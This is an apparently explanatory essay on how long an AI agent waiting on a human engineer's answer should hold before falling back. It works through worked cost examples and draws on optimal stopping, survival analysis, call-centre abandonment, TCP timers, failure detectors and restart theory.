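The rule also applies to an agent with several open questions. The textbook chapter describes a problem that Starr, Wardrop and Woodroofe studied in 1976, in which someone fishes in a lake with a known number of fish and pays for the time. If each fish's bite rate only falls over time, the best plan is to stop when that rate, multiplied by the number of fish left, no longer covers the cost of time. Suppose the agent has sent three questions to three engineers, who answer independently. Each question would cost $600 to work around, and the shop stays closed until the agent stops holding. Counting from when it sent the questions, the agent should hold for up to 26 hours if all three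 are still open, 17 hours if two are and eight hours if one is. If the first answer arrives after 20 hours, the agent should immediately work around the other two questions, because the 17-hour limit has passed.

### The best limit for the shop

For the engineer's curve, the expected cost is

C(L) = 200 · (1 − (1 + L)^(−0.5)) + 600 · (1 + L)^(−1.5)

| Time limit | Average cost of holding | Chance of having to fall back | Total expected cost |
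|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0 | 100% | $600 |
| 5 minutes | $8 | 89% | $540 |
| 30 minutes | $37 | 54% | $363 |
| 2 hours | $85 | 19% | $200 |
| 6 hours | $124 | 5.4% | $157 |
| 8 hours | $133 | 3.7% | $156 |
| 24 hours | $160 | 0.8% | $165 |
| No limit | $200 | 0% | $200 |

Most of the saving comes from the first two hours. After that the total changes slowly, and any limit between 4 and 24 hours costs at most $10 more than the best one. A rough estimate of the curve is therefore enough, but the agent should avoid limits of a few minutes.

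An agent that knew the engineer's two-hour average but assumed a constant response rate would never stop waiting, and would pay an average of $200 per question instead of $156. The $44 difference comes entirely from the one question in 27 that is still open after eight hours. At that point, falling back costs $600, whereas holding until the engineer replies costs another $1,800 on average. The other 26 questions cost the same either way, so the mistake could go unnoticed for weeks.

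If there were no old server and the agent could only hold or overwrite the records, F would be $2,000 and the best waiting limit would be 29 hours, at an expected cost of $176. The agent should wait longer when its best alternative to waiting is worse. This calculation treats the risk of an irreversible loss as equivalent to its average cost of $2,000.

### What one limit for every request gets wrong

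For any curve of the form S(t) = (b / (b + t))^a, the best limit is

L = a · F/c − b

or zero if this is negative. The ratio F/c is the number of hours of holding that cost as much as falling back. The table applies the formula to the shop and to five variations, each of which changes one thing. In the last row, the engineer's curve starts only when the engineer wakes up.

| Request | Best limit | Cost with the best limit | Cost with a 30-minute limit | Cost with an 8-hour limit |
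|---|---|---|---|---|
| The database example | 8 hours | $156 | $363 | $156 |
| No old server, so the alternative costs $2,000 | 29 hours | $176 | $1,125 | $207 |
| Holiday sale: the closed shop loses $1,000 an hour | Zero | $600 | $694 | $1,356 |
| The shop stays open, and waiting costs $10 an hour | 89 hours | $19 | $330 | $36 |
| The engineer takes four times as long | 5 hours | $444 | $549 | $454 |
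| The engineer is asleep for the next six hours | Zero | $600 | $650 | $800 |

If each of the six requests came up once, they would cost $1,994 in total with individual limits, but just over $3,000 with the best single limit. A thirty-minute limit is far too short for the second and fourth requests, and an eight-hour limit is far too long for the third. An agent could avoid most of the extra cost by setting each limit from F and c alone, even if it used the same response curve for everyone.

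In the slow engineer's row, the agent stops waiting sooner than it does for the normal engineer, which may be surprising because people often give slow repliers more time. The slow engineer's response rate starts at a quarter of the normal engineer's, so it takes less time to drop to one answer per six hours. If an engineer is nine or more times as slow as normal, the agent shouldn't wait at all.

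### When the engineer is asleep

The one-step rule fails if the response rate is low now but will rise later, which can happen in the first few minutes after the agent asks. On the earlier log-normal curve with a median of one hour, the rate is below one answer per six hours for the first four minutes, because few people could have read the question and replied by then. An agent that applied the rule immediately would fall back and pay $600. If it ignored the low rate in those four minutes and held for up to 19½ hours, it would pay $165 on average.

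Mandelbaum and Shimkin analysed response rates that rise and then fall. Such a rate can cross the critical level c/F twice. The first crossing, on the way up, is a particularly bad time to stop, because the agent has already waited through the slow period and a reply is becoming more likely. The second is the best time to stop, provided that waiting until then is better than not waiting at all. If the rate only rises, the agent should either stop waiting at once or never stop.

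Sleep causes the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose the agent asks its question at 4 a.m., and nobody will be awake until 7 a.m., when the engineer's usual curve starts. The response rate is zero until then, so under the one-step rule the agent would fall back immediately, at a cost of $600. But holding until 7 a.m. costs $300, and the agent then faces the original problem, which costs $156 with the best limit. Holding therefore costs $456 in total, so the agent should wait, and stop at 3 p.m. if it still has no answer.

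If the engineer will be asleep for another six hours, holding would cost $756, so the agent should fall back immediately. The break-even point is 4 hours 27 minutes of remaining sleep. For an engineer who wakes at 7 a.m., the agent should fall back if it asks before about 2:30 a.m. and hold if it asks later. If it asked at 1 a.m. and mistakenly held until 4 a.m., it should keep holding, because the $300 spent waiting is gone and the choice is now the same as for a question asked at 4 a.m.

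The textbook chapter describes a repair by Biesterfeld, the one-time look-ahead rule. The agent compares stopping now with stopping at each fixed future time, rather than only a moment later, and holds if any of them is better. At 4 a.m., a limit eleven hours ahead costs $456, so the agent holds. For one unanswered question, this rule always finds the best plan, because silence is the only thing the agent can observe. If it could also see the engineer come online, a plan that depended on what it saw might do better.

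A later rise in the response rate doesn't always justify waiting. In the mixture where 80% of answers centre on one hour and 20% on two days, the late group's response rate peaks at about 0.04 per hour. Waiting for those late answers could be worthwhile only if falling back cost more than about $2,600, the equivalent of 26 closed hours, so the shop should not wait for them.

### A limit without a response curve

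An agent with no record of past replies can use a rule from the ski rental problem. A skier who doesn't know how many days they will ski must decide each day whether to rent skis again or buy a pair. The rule is to keep renting until the total rent equals the purchase price and then buy. For the shop, the agent would hold for six hours, when the cost of waiting reaches the $600 cost of the fallback, and then fall back.

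Waiting up to six hours before falling back never costs more than twice the best choice in hindsight. Someone who knew the response time T in advance would pay the smaller of c · T and F. If the answer arrives within six hours, the agent also pays c · T. If it doesn't, the agent pays $600 for holding and $600 for falling back, a total of $1,200, when falling back at once would have cost $600.

No other fixed limit has a better guarantee. In the worst case for a limit of L hours, the answer would have arrived just after the agent fell back, so the agent pays c · L + F. If L is shorter than six hours, holding slightly longer would have cost only about c · L, so the agent pays 1 + F/(c · L) times the best cost. With a 30-minute limit, that is $650 instead of $50, or 13 times as much. If L is longer than six hours, falling back at once would have cost only F, so the agent pays 1 + c · L/F times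 the best cost. With an eight-hour limit, that is 2.3 times as much.

With the engineer's curve, the six-hour limit costs $157 on average, just over a dollar more than the best limit. The two limits are close because the engineer's tail exponent a isn't far above 1 and the time scale b is short compared with six hours. If answers instead arrive at a constant rate of 0.5 per hour, the agent should never stop waiting, and the six-hour limit costs $220 instead of $200.

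The rule does badly when the agent ignores something it knows. If the engineer will be asleep for the next six hours, the agent holds the whole time, falls back just as the engineer wakes up, and pays the full $1,200. The guarantee only limits the cost to a multiple of what the best choice in hindsight would have cost, which may itself be high, and it requires the agent to know F and c. But it applies even if the engineer never replies, whereas an agent that assumed a constant reply rate might hold forever.

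### How long people wait

Psychologists have studied whether people give up waiting at a sensible time. McGuire and Kable (2012) concluded in *Decision makers calibrate behavioral persistence on the basis of time-interval experience* that people adjust how long they wait to the delays they have experienced. *The effects of acute stress on the calibration of persistence* describes a typical task. A green token worth nothing appears on a screen, and after a random delay it turns blue and is worth ten cents. Participants can sell the token at any time and then get a new one. They have seven minutes to earn as much as they can, so time spent on one token leaves less time for others. If most tokens turn blue quickly and a few take very long, participants should sell a token that is still green after a short wait.

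In *Rational Temporal Predictions Can Underlie Apparent Failures to Delay Gratification*, McGuire and Kable later applied this idea to self-control. They argue that people who start waiting for something better and then settle for less may be following a consistent plan, rather than changing their minds or losing willpower. If the expected remaining wait grows as time passes, it makes sense to wait for a while and then give up. They found that in several everyday settings, people's predictions of the remaining delay grew with the time already waited. Their model can also account for differences between children in the marshmallow test, where a child can eat one treat now or wait for an adult to return and get two. A child who gives up after several minutes might reasonably have concluded that the adult would be gone for a long time. Giving up can therefore be rational, but this doesn't establish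 that any particular child gave up for that reason.

People also seem to respond to the cost of waiting. In *High monetary reward rates and caloric rewards decrease temporal persistence*, participants gave up sooner when they had been earning money at a higher average rate, as they should if each second of waiting costs them more. They also gave up sooner after a caloric drink. The paper attributes this to greater risk aversion, which h(t) · F > c leaves out.

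People often misjudge exactly when to quit, however. *When to quit*, a clinical study of depression, used a version of the token task in which the best limit was three seconds. On trials where participants didn't quit immediately, they waited about two to three seconds too long on average. Some groups with depression overstayed by more than the comparison group.

Time already spent waiting can also distort the decision. *Sunk cost sensitivity during change-of-mind decisions* analysed tasks in which subjects could abandon a countdown to a reward. The longer they had waited, the more likely they were to stay to the end, and this was only partly because less time remained. An agent that copied human patience might therefore learn to hold for too long. But these experiments involve small rewards and short delays, so the results may not apply when a business is losing money by the hour.

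### Callers who hang up

Call centres offer a closer parallel to the agent's problem, because a caller on hold usually can't see the queue. Mandelbaum and Shimkin assumed that each caller knows the general pattern of waiting times and chooses the best moment to hang up. Callers differ in how much they value the service and how much they dislike waiting.

In the standard mathematical model of a call centre, the chance of getting through in the next moment never falls as the wait goes on, so a rational caller should either hang up immediately or stay until someone answers. Real callers don't behave like that. Mandelbaum and Shimkin cite AT&T studies in which 44% of callers hung up when the wait was 15 seconds and 69% when it was 30 seconds.

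They suggested three reasons for the mismatch. One is that each extra minute of waiting is more unpleasant than the last, an explanation that *Rational Abandonment from Tele-Queues* (Shimkin and Mandelbaum, 2004) develops. Another is that callers' beliefs about waiting times may be wrong, especially about very long waits, which they rarely experience. The third, which Mandelbaum and Shimkin worked out in the earlier article, is that the queue differs from the standard model because each caller has some chance of ending up in a position where nobody will ever answer. Callers don't know whether this has happened to them, but a long silence makes it more likely, so the response rate eventually falls and it can become rational to hang up after a finite wait.

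The callers' decisions also affect each other. When some hang up, the rest get through sooner, which makes waiting more attractive. Mandelbaum and Shimkin proved that their model has exactly one equilibrium, in which each caller waits the best length of time given how long the others wait. Thirty agents that share one engineer would affect each other in the same way. If they all adopted new limits, the response curve they had measured would change, and they would have to measure it again.

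Mandelbaum and Shimkin left testing their model on callers to later work. *Adaptive behavior of impatient customers in tele-queues* (2002) combined theory with empirical support for a related premise, that callers adapt their patience to the service they expect.

Mandelbaum and Shimkin mention a real case of the forgotten caller, in data that the telephone engineer Conny Palm used in the 1950s to study how much delays annoyed people. Some subscribers in the Stockholm area had misdialled and got no ringing tone, so they could have waited forever.

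## How can an agent tell whether an answer will ever come?

An agent usually can't be sure whether an answer will come, but it can estimate the probability from past requests and update that estimate as it waits. This requires records of unanswered questions, which many logs leave out. An agent that gives up quickly makes the problem worse, because it never finds out whether an answer would have come later.

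### What a log of answers leaves out

Suppose an agent sends the engineer a batch of questions and checks its log an hour later. On the engineer's curve, S(t) = (1 + t)^(−1.5), 65% of the questions have an answer by then, and those answers took 22 minutes on average. The true average is two hours. The log's entries are correct, but their average is too low because the slow answers haven't arrived yet.

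Reading the log later doesn't fully solve this. If the agent always falls back after eight hours and records nothing after that, the replies it records will take 1 hour 5 minutes on average, however many it collects. Statisticians call a record censored if it tells us only that a request was still unanswered when recording stopped. Pending and abandoned requests are both censored. Dropping them removes mostly slow cases, because a quick answer would have arrived in time to be counted.

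Studies of coding agents sometimes leave out unresolved requests too. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 797 pull requests made with Claude Code and removed the 54 that were still open. In the final sample, 83.8% had been merged. If that share held for all 743 closed requests and none of the 54 was ever merged, the share for all 797 would be 78%. The omission changes the acceptance rate only modestly, but it would distort an estimate of waiting times more.

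### Five requests

The Kaplan-Meier estimate keeps each censored record for as long as it is informative. Suppose the agent has made five requests. Three got answers, after one, two and four hours, and the agent gave up on the other two after three and six hours. At each answer time i, the method takes the number of answers, dᵢ, and the number of requests still open just before, nᵢ:

S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all answer times up to t

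| Time | Event | Open just before | Multiply by | Estimated S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Answer | 5 | 4/5 | 80% |
| 2 hours | Answer | 4 | 3/4 | 60% |
| 3 hours | Agent gives up | 3 | – | 60% |
| 4 hours | Answer | 2 | 1/2 | 30% |
| 6 hours | Agent gives up | 1 | – | 30% |

The Kaplan-Meier estimate is that 30% of requests are still open after four hours, whereas the answered requests alone would suggest that none are. Giving each request a starting weight of 20% leads to the same result. When the agent gives up on one request after three hours, its weight is split equally between the two that are still open, so each of them then counts for 30%.

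The agent can use this estimate in the cost formula for a time limit without fitting a curve. With a limit of four hours, it holds for three hours on average and falls back 30% of the time, which costs $300 + $180 = $480. A limit of six hours costs $540, and falling back at once costs $600. If the agent had used only the answered requests, it would have expected to pay $233 and never need the old server. Five records are far too few to rely on, but the calculation is the same for a larger sample.

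The method assumes that the requests the agent stopped watching would have been answered at the same rate as the ones it kept watching. This holds, up to the time limit, if the agent stops watching only when a fixed limit is reached. If it instead gives up because it has seen the engineer leave for a holiday, the assumption fails and its estimate will be too optimistic.

The right-hand end of the curve is easy to misread. The first answer lowers the estimate by 20 percentage points and the last lowers it by 30. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* that late steps are larger because fewer cases remain, so a reader should look at how often the steps come rather than their height. The flat stretch from four to six hours is also based on a single request, which is very weak evidence that 30% of questions never get an answer.

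### Ten reply times and their average

Even a complete log gives a poor estimate of the mean if reply times are heavy-tailed. On the engineer's curve, only 0.8% of answers take more than a day, but they contribute 30% of the two-hour mean. A log of ten replies has a 92% chance of containing none of these slow answers, and such logs average about 1 hour 25 minutes. Logs with at least one average almost nine hours. So an agent with ten records will probably underestimate the mean, and if it doesn't, it will probably overestimate it by a lot.

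The agent doesn't need the mean, because the expected loss from a time limit depends only on S(t) up to that limit. An answer that takes a month affects this part of the curve no more than one that takes two days, so the share of questions still open after eight hours is a much steadier figure to collect than the mean.

### Questions that nobody will answer

The engineer's curve has assumed so far that every question gets an answer in the end. In practice a spam filter may catch the message, or the engineer may think that a colleague has dealt with it. Medical statisticians have a model for this. In 1949 Boag proposed that treatment permanently cures some proportion of cancer patients, while the survival times of the rest follow a log-normal distribution. Applied to questions, a mixture cure model of this kind is

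S(t) = p + (1 − p) · S₀(t)

where p is the never-answer share and S₀(t) describes the questions that will get an answer eventually. In 1982 Farewell let the cured share depend on each patient's characteristics. An agent could likewise let p depend on who receives the question.

Suppose that p is 10% and that S₀(t) is the engineer's usual curve. By Bayes' rule, the probability that no answer will ever come, given t hours of silence, is

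P(never | T > t) = p / (p + (1 − p) · S₀(t))

Out of 1,000 questions, 100 will never get an answer. After 3 hours 25 minutes, those 100 are still open, along with about 97 of the other 900. The probability that an open question will never be answered is therefore 100/197, or 51%. That probability is 10% at the start, 24% after one hour, 75% after eight hours and 93% after a day.

This is also when the agent should fall back, because it should hold only while the response rate is above one answer per six hours. Among questions that will get an answer, the rate after 3 hours 25 minutes is 1.5/4.42 = 0.34 per hour. But only 49% of the questions still open will get one, so the overall rate is 0.17 per hour, or one per six hours. The best limit has therefore fallen from eight hours to about 3.4 hours.

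| Never-answer share | Best limit | Probability of "never" at that limit | Cost with the best limit | Cost with an 8-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 hours | 0% | $156 | $156 |
| 1% | 6.5 hours | 17% | $167 | $168 |
| 5% | 4.4 hours | 40% | $206 | $218 |
| 10% | 3.4 hours | 51% | $247 | $280 |
| 25% | 2.1 hours | 65% | $350 | $467 |
| 50% | 1.2 hours | 76% | $484 | $778 |

A rough estimate of p is good enough. If p is 10% and the agent believes it is 5%, the agent holds an hour too long and loses about $3 per question. But holding without a limit now has an infinite expected cost.

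The chance that no answer will ever come can justify a limit on waiting even when nothing else does. If the engineer eventually answers every question, at a constant rate of 0.5 per hour, the agent should hold until the answer comes. But if 10% of questions never get an answer and the rest still get one at that rate, the agent should fall back after 5 hours 47 minutes, when the probability that no answer will come reaches two-thirds.

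The agent shouldn't wait until it is sure that no answer will come. Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues (2026) report in *A Parametric Framework for Assessing and Estimating Sufficient Follow-up Time* that some cancer researchers define the time to cure as the moment when a surviving patient has a 95% probability of being cured. By that standard, the agent would wait almost 30 hours before giving up on the engineer, at an expected cost of $509 instead of $247. The 51% also doesn't settle whether this particular question will be answered, since Mudunkotuwa and colleagues warn that cure models describe proportions in a population and shouldn't be used to classify individuals.

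### Purchases that come late

Online advertisers have the same difficulty. They want to know what proportion of people who click on an advertisement go on to buy something, but the purchase can come up to a month later. If they count everyone who hasn't bought yet as a "no", the rate looks too low. Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) uses one model to predict whether a person will buy and a second to predict the delay. Someone who still hasn't bought long after the predicted delay counts as a "no", while the lack of a purchase a few minutes after a click tells the advertiser almost nothing.

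*A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (Yoshikawa and Imai, 2018) describes how such a model learns. Each click has a hidden variable for whether it will ever lead to a purchase. The algorithm alternates between two steps. First, it uses the current estimates in the last formula to calculate the probability that each click that hasn't yet led to a purchase eventually will. Then it uses those probabilities to improve the estimates.

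Chapelle assumed that delays follow an exponential distribution, which again implies a constant response rate. Yoshikawa and Imai object that real delays often don't follow that distribution, and that they rise and fall periodically and differ from case to case. Their model builds the response rate from many small bumps along the time axis, and it predicted purchases better than the exponential model on a real dataset.

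The assumption would matter for the shop too. Suppose the agent assumed that, for questions that will be answered, replies arrive at a constant rate, with the correct mean wait of two hours. After one hour it would put the probability that no answer will ever come at 15% instead of 24%, which would make it too patient. After 12 hours it would be too certain that no answer was coming, putting the probability at 98% instead of 84%.

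### Never, or just late?

Estimating p requires watching until almost every answer that will come has come. If watching stops earlier, late answers look like missing ones. Silva-Resende and colleagues note that this often inflates the estimated cure share. But a fitted curve can err in either direction. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe an analysis of six cancer trials, each at two dates, in which cure models' early estimates of mean survival sometimes differed meaningfully from the later ones, in a direction that could not have been predicted.

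Strictly, the agent should watch for longer than the slowest possible answer would take. The engineer's curve has no such limit, so the agent has to accept some error. Silva-Resende and colleagues propose calculating when the whole curve comes within a chosen distance of its final level. They do this for the Weibull distribution, but the idea also applies to the engineer's curve. With a 10% never-answer share and a tolerance of one percentage point, the agent has to watch the engineer's questions for 19 hours. If the tail exponent were 0.5, as for Darwin's and Einstein's letters, it would have to watch for 337 days. The distinction between an unanswered question and a late one becomes less meaningful as the tail gets heavier.

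Waiting longer also makes the records less current. An agent that waits a month before marking a question as unanswered gets accurate records, but they describe how the engineer behaved a month ago.

### Silence that the agent causes

An agent's own time limit can keep it from learning whether later answers would come. Suppose an agent always falls back after five minutes and then stops watching. On the original curve, where the engineer eventually answers every question, it gets an answer 11% of the time. Its records fit that curve and an engineer who answers 11% of questions within five minutes and ignores the rest equally well. If the agent believes the second account, five minutes seems a sensible limit, since the wait costs $8 and has an 11% chance of saving $600. So it keeps the limit and pays $540 per question on average, when an eight-hour limit would cost $156. More data won't correct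 the mistake, because every new record also stops at five minutes.

*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,262 pull requests in which coding agents tried to make software faster. One of the agents, Devin, closes its own request if nothing happens for a week. In one project, it posted "Closing due to inactivity for more than 7 days" and closed the request a second later, although no human had commented. The paper reports 37 such closures, at a median of 209.8 hours (nearly nine days) after the request was opened. Of the 37 requests, 26 contained no human text.

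The dataset lists all 37 requests as rejections, but Qi and colleagues caution that the recorded time reflects Devin's inactivity rule, not a human decision. Leaving them out raises the share of Devin's closed requests that were merged from 30% to 41%. Nobody can say how many of the 37 a person would eventually have accepted. Late acceptances do happen, since 6% of merges across all the agents in the study took more than a week. Qi and colleagues left 157 open requests out of their acceptance rates.

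Treating the 37 closures as censored records would be better than treating them as answers, but it wouldn't fully fix the problem. Devin's rule closes requests that have gone quiet and leaves open those with recent activity, so the open ones are probably more likely to get a decision. This breaks the Kaplan-Meier assumption that censored requests have the same prospects as those still open. A time limit counted from when the request was made wouldn't have this effect.

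Many open-source projects set a similar rule with the Stale Bot, which labels a pull request after 60 days of inactivity and closes it after seven more. *Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?* (Rahman, Akter and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,234 pull requests that the bot had marked in 19 projects. Late feedback and unclear follow-up were common reasons for the silence, but many requests were stuck on technical problems such as failing checks. An agent in that position could be waiting for a reviewer who is waiting for the agent to fix something, so before it concludes that no answer will come, it should check whether it still has something to do.

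### Looking beyond the limit

The easiest remedy is to keep watching for a reply after falling back. The shop is open again by then, so waiting longer does almost no harm, and the agent can record whether an answer arrives after ten hours, after three days or not at all. The engineer may not bother to reply after seeing that the shop has reopened, so the agent should make clear that it still needs the decision. This is true, because somebody has to settle what happens to the mismatched records. The agent should also record when it fell back, so that a later analysis can check whether replies slowed down at that point.

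When falling back ends the question, the agent can't do this, but it can hold a few requests for longer than its usual limit. It should choose them at random from requests that cost little to hold, because if it waits longer only when it expects a reply, it will learn only about the cases where it expected one. If 10% of questions are never answered, holding for up to 24 hours instead of the best limit costs the closed shop about $200 extra per question. If the shop could stay open and waiting cost $10 an hour, the same experiment would cost about $6. Reply times from the open shop apply to the closed shop only if the engineer answers equally fast in both cases, and people may well hurry when a shop is closed.

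*Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (Vernade, Cappé and Perchet, 2017) studies a learner that must keep choosing between options before all the results are in. In one version of the problem, the learner never sees results that arrive after a cut-off. To correct for the delay, the learner divides the number of successes seen so far by the number that would have appeared by now if every attempt were going to succeed, rather than by the number of attempts. Suppose an agent sent 20 questions an hour ago and has 12 answers, a raw share of 60%. Only about 65% of eventual answers arrive within an hour, so an engineer who answers every question would have sent about 12.9 by now, and the corrected share is 12/12.9, or 93%.

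This lets the agent learn from recent questions without waiting for them to finish. But the agent must already know the distribution of delays, and one that has always left after five minutes doesn't. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues mention newer estimators that use extreme-value theory to extrapolate the end of the curve when the observation period is too short. These also depend on an assumption about the unobserved part of the curve, so a few long waits are a better remedy.

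### Predicting who will reply

So far the agent has learned only from how long it has waited, but it could also use what it knows about the person. For email, past reply times were the best predictor of later ones, but whether someone will reply at all seems harder to predict than how quickly. Kooti and colleagues tried to predict whether a given reply would be the last in its thread, and so whether another answer would come. Their model was right 65.9% of the time, compared with about 51% for the baseline. They also found that the last reply in a thread was typically much slower than the ones before it, and suggested that a long delay could signal that a conversation is ending. An agent whose engineer has begun to answer more slowly might therefore raise its estimate of p for the next question.

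An agent can also use a forecast of the person's availability to decide which hours of silence to count. *Coordinate* (Horvitz, Koch and colleagues, 2002) describes a system built at Microsoft that forecast when a colleague would be present and available. It learned from the person's device activity and calendar, the time of day and the day of the week. Suppose the agent has waited 3 hours 25 minutes, and the calendar shows that the engineer spent three of those hours in a meeting without a laptop. Only the other 25 minutes are informative, so the probability that no answer will ever come is 16% rather than 51%, and the agent should decide by the expected response from now on. If the engineer was at their desk the whole time, all of the silence counts. Such forecasts require surveillance, which some of Friday's users had already objected to.

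A new responder has no history, so the agent has to start from other people's. How quickly it should move away from that starting point depends on how much people differ. Suppose engineers in general ignore 10% of questions, and a new one ignores the first question the agent sends. If engineers are all fairly similar, their history might count as ten earlier questions to this engineer, one of them ignored. The estimated chance that this engineer ignores a question then rises to 2/11, or 18%, and the limit for the next question falls from 3 hours 25 minutes to about 2 hours 35 minutes. If most engineers answer nearly everything and a few answer nothing, the same history might count as only one earlier question. The estimate then rises to 1.1/2, or 55%, and the limit falls to about an hour.

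## Does asking again help?

Asking again shortens the wait if the first message got lost or the engineer forgot it. If the engineer is asleep or always replies slowly, a reminder changes little, and too many reminders can delay the answer. Computers have resent unanswered messages for decades, so an agent can borrow some of their well-tested rules, though people react to repetition differently than computers do.

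### When computers send again

Most internet traffic relies on TCP, a set of rules for getting data across an unreliable network. The sender splits the data into packets, and the receiver confirms the ones that arrive. If a packet isn't confirmed within a time limit, the sender sends it again, although it has no way to distinguish a lost packet from a late one.

The original rule was to track the average round-trip time and wait about twice that long before resending a packet. Jacobson (1988), in *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, pointed out that round-trip times vary far more when a network is busy. Waiting twice the average is enough only when the network is at or below 30% of its capacity. Above that, senders resend packets that are merely late. Jacobson proposed tracking the variation as well as the average.

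The current standard, which Paxson, Allman and colleagues set out in *Computing TCP's Retransmission Timer* (2011), still works this way. The sender keeps a running average A and a running deviation D, the typical distance between a measurement and that average. The first measurement sets A to its own value and D to half of it. After each new round-trip time R, the sender calculates

D ← ¾ · D + ¼ · |A − R|

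A ← ⅞ · A + ⅛ · R

limit = A + 4 · D

Suppose an agent timed the engineer in the database example like this, and the first two answers took 20 and 40 minutes. The limit would be 60 minutes after the first answer and about 73 after the second. If the third answer took ten hours, the limit would rise to almost 12 hours, and another 20-minute answer would lower it only to 10 hours 21 minutes. With heavy-tailed reply times, one slow answer can dominate both running figures. The formula also leaves out the downsides of waiting and of the alternative. This omission is acceptable in TCP because the alternative to waiting is to send one more packet, which uses few resources.

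Each time the limit expires, the sender doubles it, so the gaps between copies grow from one second to two, four and eight. Repeated silence suggests that the network is overloaded, and copies sent at a steady pace would add to the load. Jacobson claimed that the gaps had to grow exponentially for this to work, but he supported the claim with an analogy to other unstable systems instead of a proof. He also conceded that in theory, with infinitely many users, even doubling can't guarantee stability.

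Resending makes response times harder to measure. If the agent asks at 9 a.m., sends a reminder at 10 and gets an answer at 10:05, the answer took either 65 minutes or five. Karn and Partridge, in *Improving Round-Trip Time Estimates in Reliable Transport Protocols*, call this retransmission ambiguity. Under Karn's rule, the sender doesn't measure round trips using packets it has sent more than once, unless a timestamp shows which copy the receiver confirmed. Von Hippel, McMillan and colleagues write in *A Formal Analysis of Karn's Algorithm* that many internet protocols measure round trips this way.

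By itself, Karn's rule would discard mostly slow replies, because only a slow reply leaves time to resend. Doubling the time limit compensates, because the longer limit stays in force until the sender gets an unambiguous measurement. An agent can use more of the information by recording the first question as censored at 10 a.m. and keeping separate records of what happens after reminders.

### A level of suspicion

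When a time limit expires, the sender treats the packet as lost, although it may have been almost as suspicious a moment earlier. Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues (2004), in *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector*, proposed reporting the suspicion itself. Their system watches for heartbeats, the regular signals that one computer sends another to show that it is still running. The suspicion level is

φ = −log₁₀ P(a heartbeat takes longer than the silence so far)

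If the watching computer stops waiting at φ = 1, about 10% of heartbeats will arrive too late. At φ = 2 about 1% will, and at φ = 3 about 0.1%. Different programs can use the same φ for different purposes. In Hayashibara and colleagues' example, a master computer hands out jobs to workers. At a low φ it stops sending new jobs to a silent worker, at a moderate φ it gives the worker's unfinished jobs to others, and at a high φ it removes the worker from its list. Similarly, an agent could send a reminder at a low φ and fall back at a higher one.

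The table converts φ into hours of silence from the engineer, using S(t) in place of the heartbeat probability.

| Suspicion level φ | Answers that take longer | Silence, engineer's curve | Silence, constant rate of 0.5 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3 h 38 min | 4 h 36 min |
| 2 | 1% | 20 h 33 min | 9 h 13 min |
| 3 | 0.1% | 99 h | 13 h 49 min |

The level φ measures how unusual the silence is, not the probability that no answer will ever come. If every question eventually gets an answer, that probability is zero however high φ rises. If 10% of questions never get one, the probability is 53% when φ, calculated from reply times for the other 90%, reaches 1. The agent therefore also needs an estimate of how many questions never get an answer.

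The conversion into percentages also depends on the assumed curve. Hayashibara and colleagues assumed that the gaps between heartbeats follow a normal distribution. They tested the detector for a week on a link between Switzerland and Japan, with nearly six million heartbeats, about 0.4% of which were lost. Many of the false alarms came from single lost heartbeats, and these stopped only when the threshold rose to between 8 and 12. Under the assumed curve, a threshold of 8 means one mistake in 100 million. The curve's tail was far too thin, and it would fit the engineer's reply times even worse. Still, Hayashibara and colleagues found that their detector performed about as well as an established one, so its flexibility had no obvious drawback. Programmers still use it, for example in Apache Pekko's *Phi Accrual Failure Detector*, part of a toolkit for programs that run on many computers.

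### Copies between computers

Large web services sometimes send a second copy of a request before the first looks lost. If the first server hasn't answered after a short delay, they send the copy to another server that holds the same data. They use whichever answer comes first and cancel the other request. Engineers call this a hedged request.

Sending a second copy of a slow request matters most when one task needs many answers. If each server is slow once in 100 requests, a page that needs answers from 100 servers is slow 63% of the time. A Google benchmark read 1,000 values spread over 100 servers and sent a copy of any request still unanswered after 10 milliseconds. This cut the 99.9th-percentile completion time from 1,800 milliseconds to 74. It added only 2% more requests, because most servers had answered before the copy was due.

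Sending a copy of a request to another server helps when the cause of the delay is temporary and affects only the first server, such as another program using the same disk. It doesn't help if the request is hard or if the same fault slows every server. With people, hedging means asking someone else. If the agent can only ask the same engineer again, it needs a reason to expect the second request to go better.

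### What a fresh start gains

Physicists and computer scientists have studied how restarting affects any process that ends after a random time, such as a search for a hidden target. Pal and Reuveni (2016), in *First Passage Under Restart*, derived a general formula. If the process starts again from scratch every τ hours until it finishes, the mean time to finish is

E[min(T, τ)] / P(T < τ)

The numerator is the average length of one round, and the denominator is the chance that a round brings an answer. On the engineer's curve, S(t) = (1 + t)^(−1.5), a round capped at 30 minutes lasts 22 minutes on average and brings an answer 46% of the time. The mean wait is therefore 22/0.456, or about 48 minutes, compared with two hours without reminders. The median falls only from 35 minutes to about 33½. The gain comes from the slowest answers. Reminders cut the share of questions still open after eight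 hours from 3.7% to about one in 17,000.

Pal and Reuveni also proved that restarting at the best fixed interval is at least as good as any random schedule. A random schedule is a mixture of fixed intervals, so it can't do better than the best of them. They cite Luby and co-workers for the corresponding analysis of randomised algorithms, which can get stuck on an unlucky path and finish sooner if restarted. TCP doubles its interval because each sender's resent packets slow down everyone else, an effect this theory leaves out.

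A restart that comes rarely and at random moments shortens the mean wait if the standard deviation of the wait T is greater than its mean. The restart replaces the rest of the current wait with a new one. A random moment is more likely to fall in a long wait than in a short one, and the average time left at that moment is E[T²] / (2 · E[T]). This is longer than the average new wait, E[T], exactly when the standard deviation exceeds the mean. At a constant response rate, the standard deviation equals the mean, so a restart gains nothing. If the standard deviation is smaller, rare restarts lengthen the mean wait, as *First passage under restart with branching* (2018) notes.

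The table shows the mean wait for three response curves, assuming every reminder draws a new response time. The log-normal curve is the one from earlier, with a median of one hour.

| Reminder sent every | Engineer's curve | Log-normal | Constant rate of 0.5 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 2 h | 1 h 39 min | 2 h |
| 8 hours | 1 h 23 min | 1 h 36 min | 2 h |
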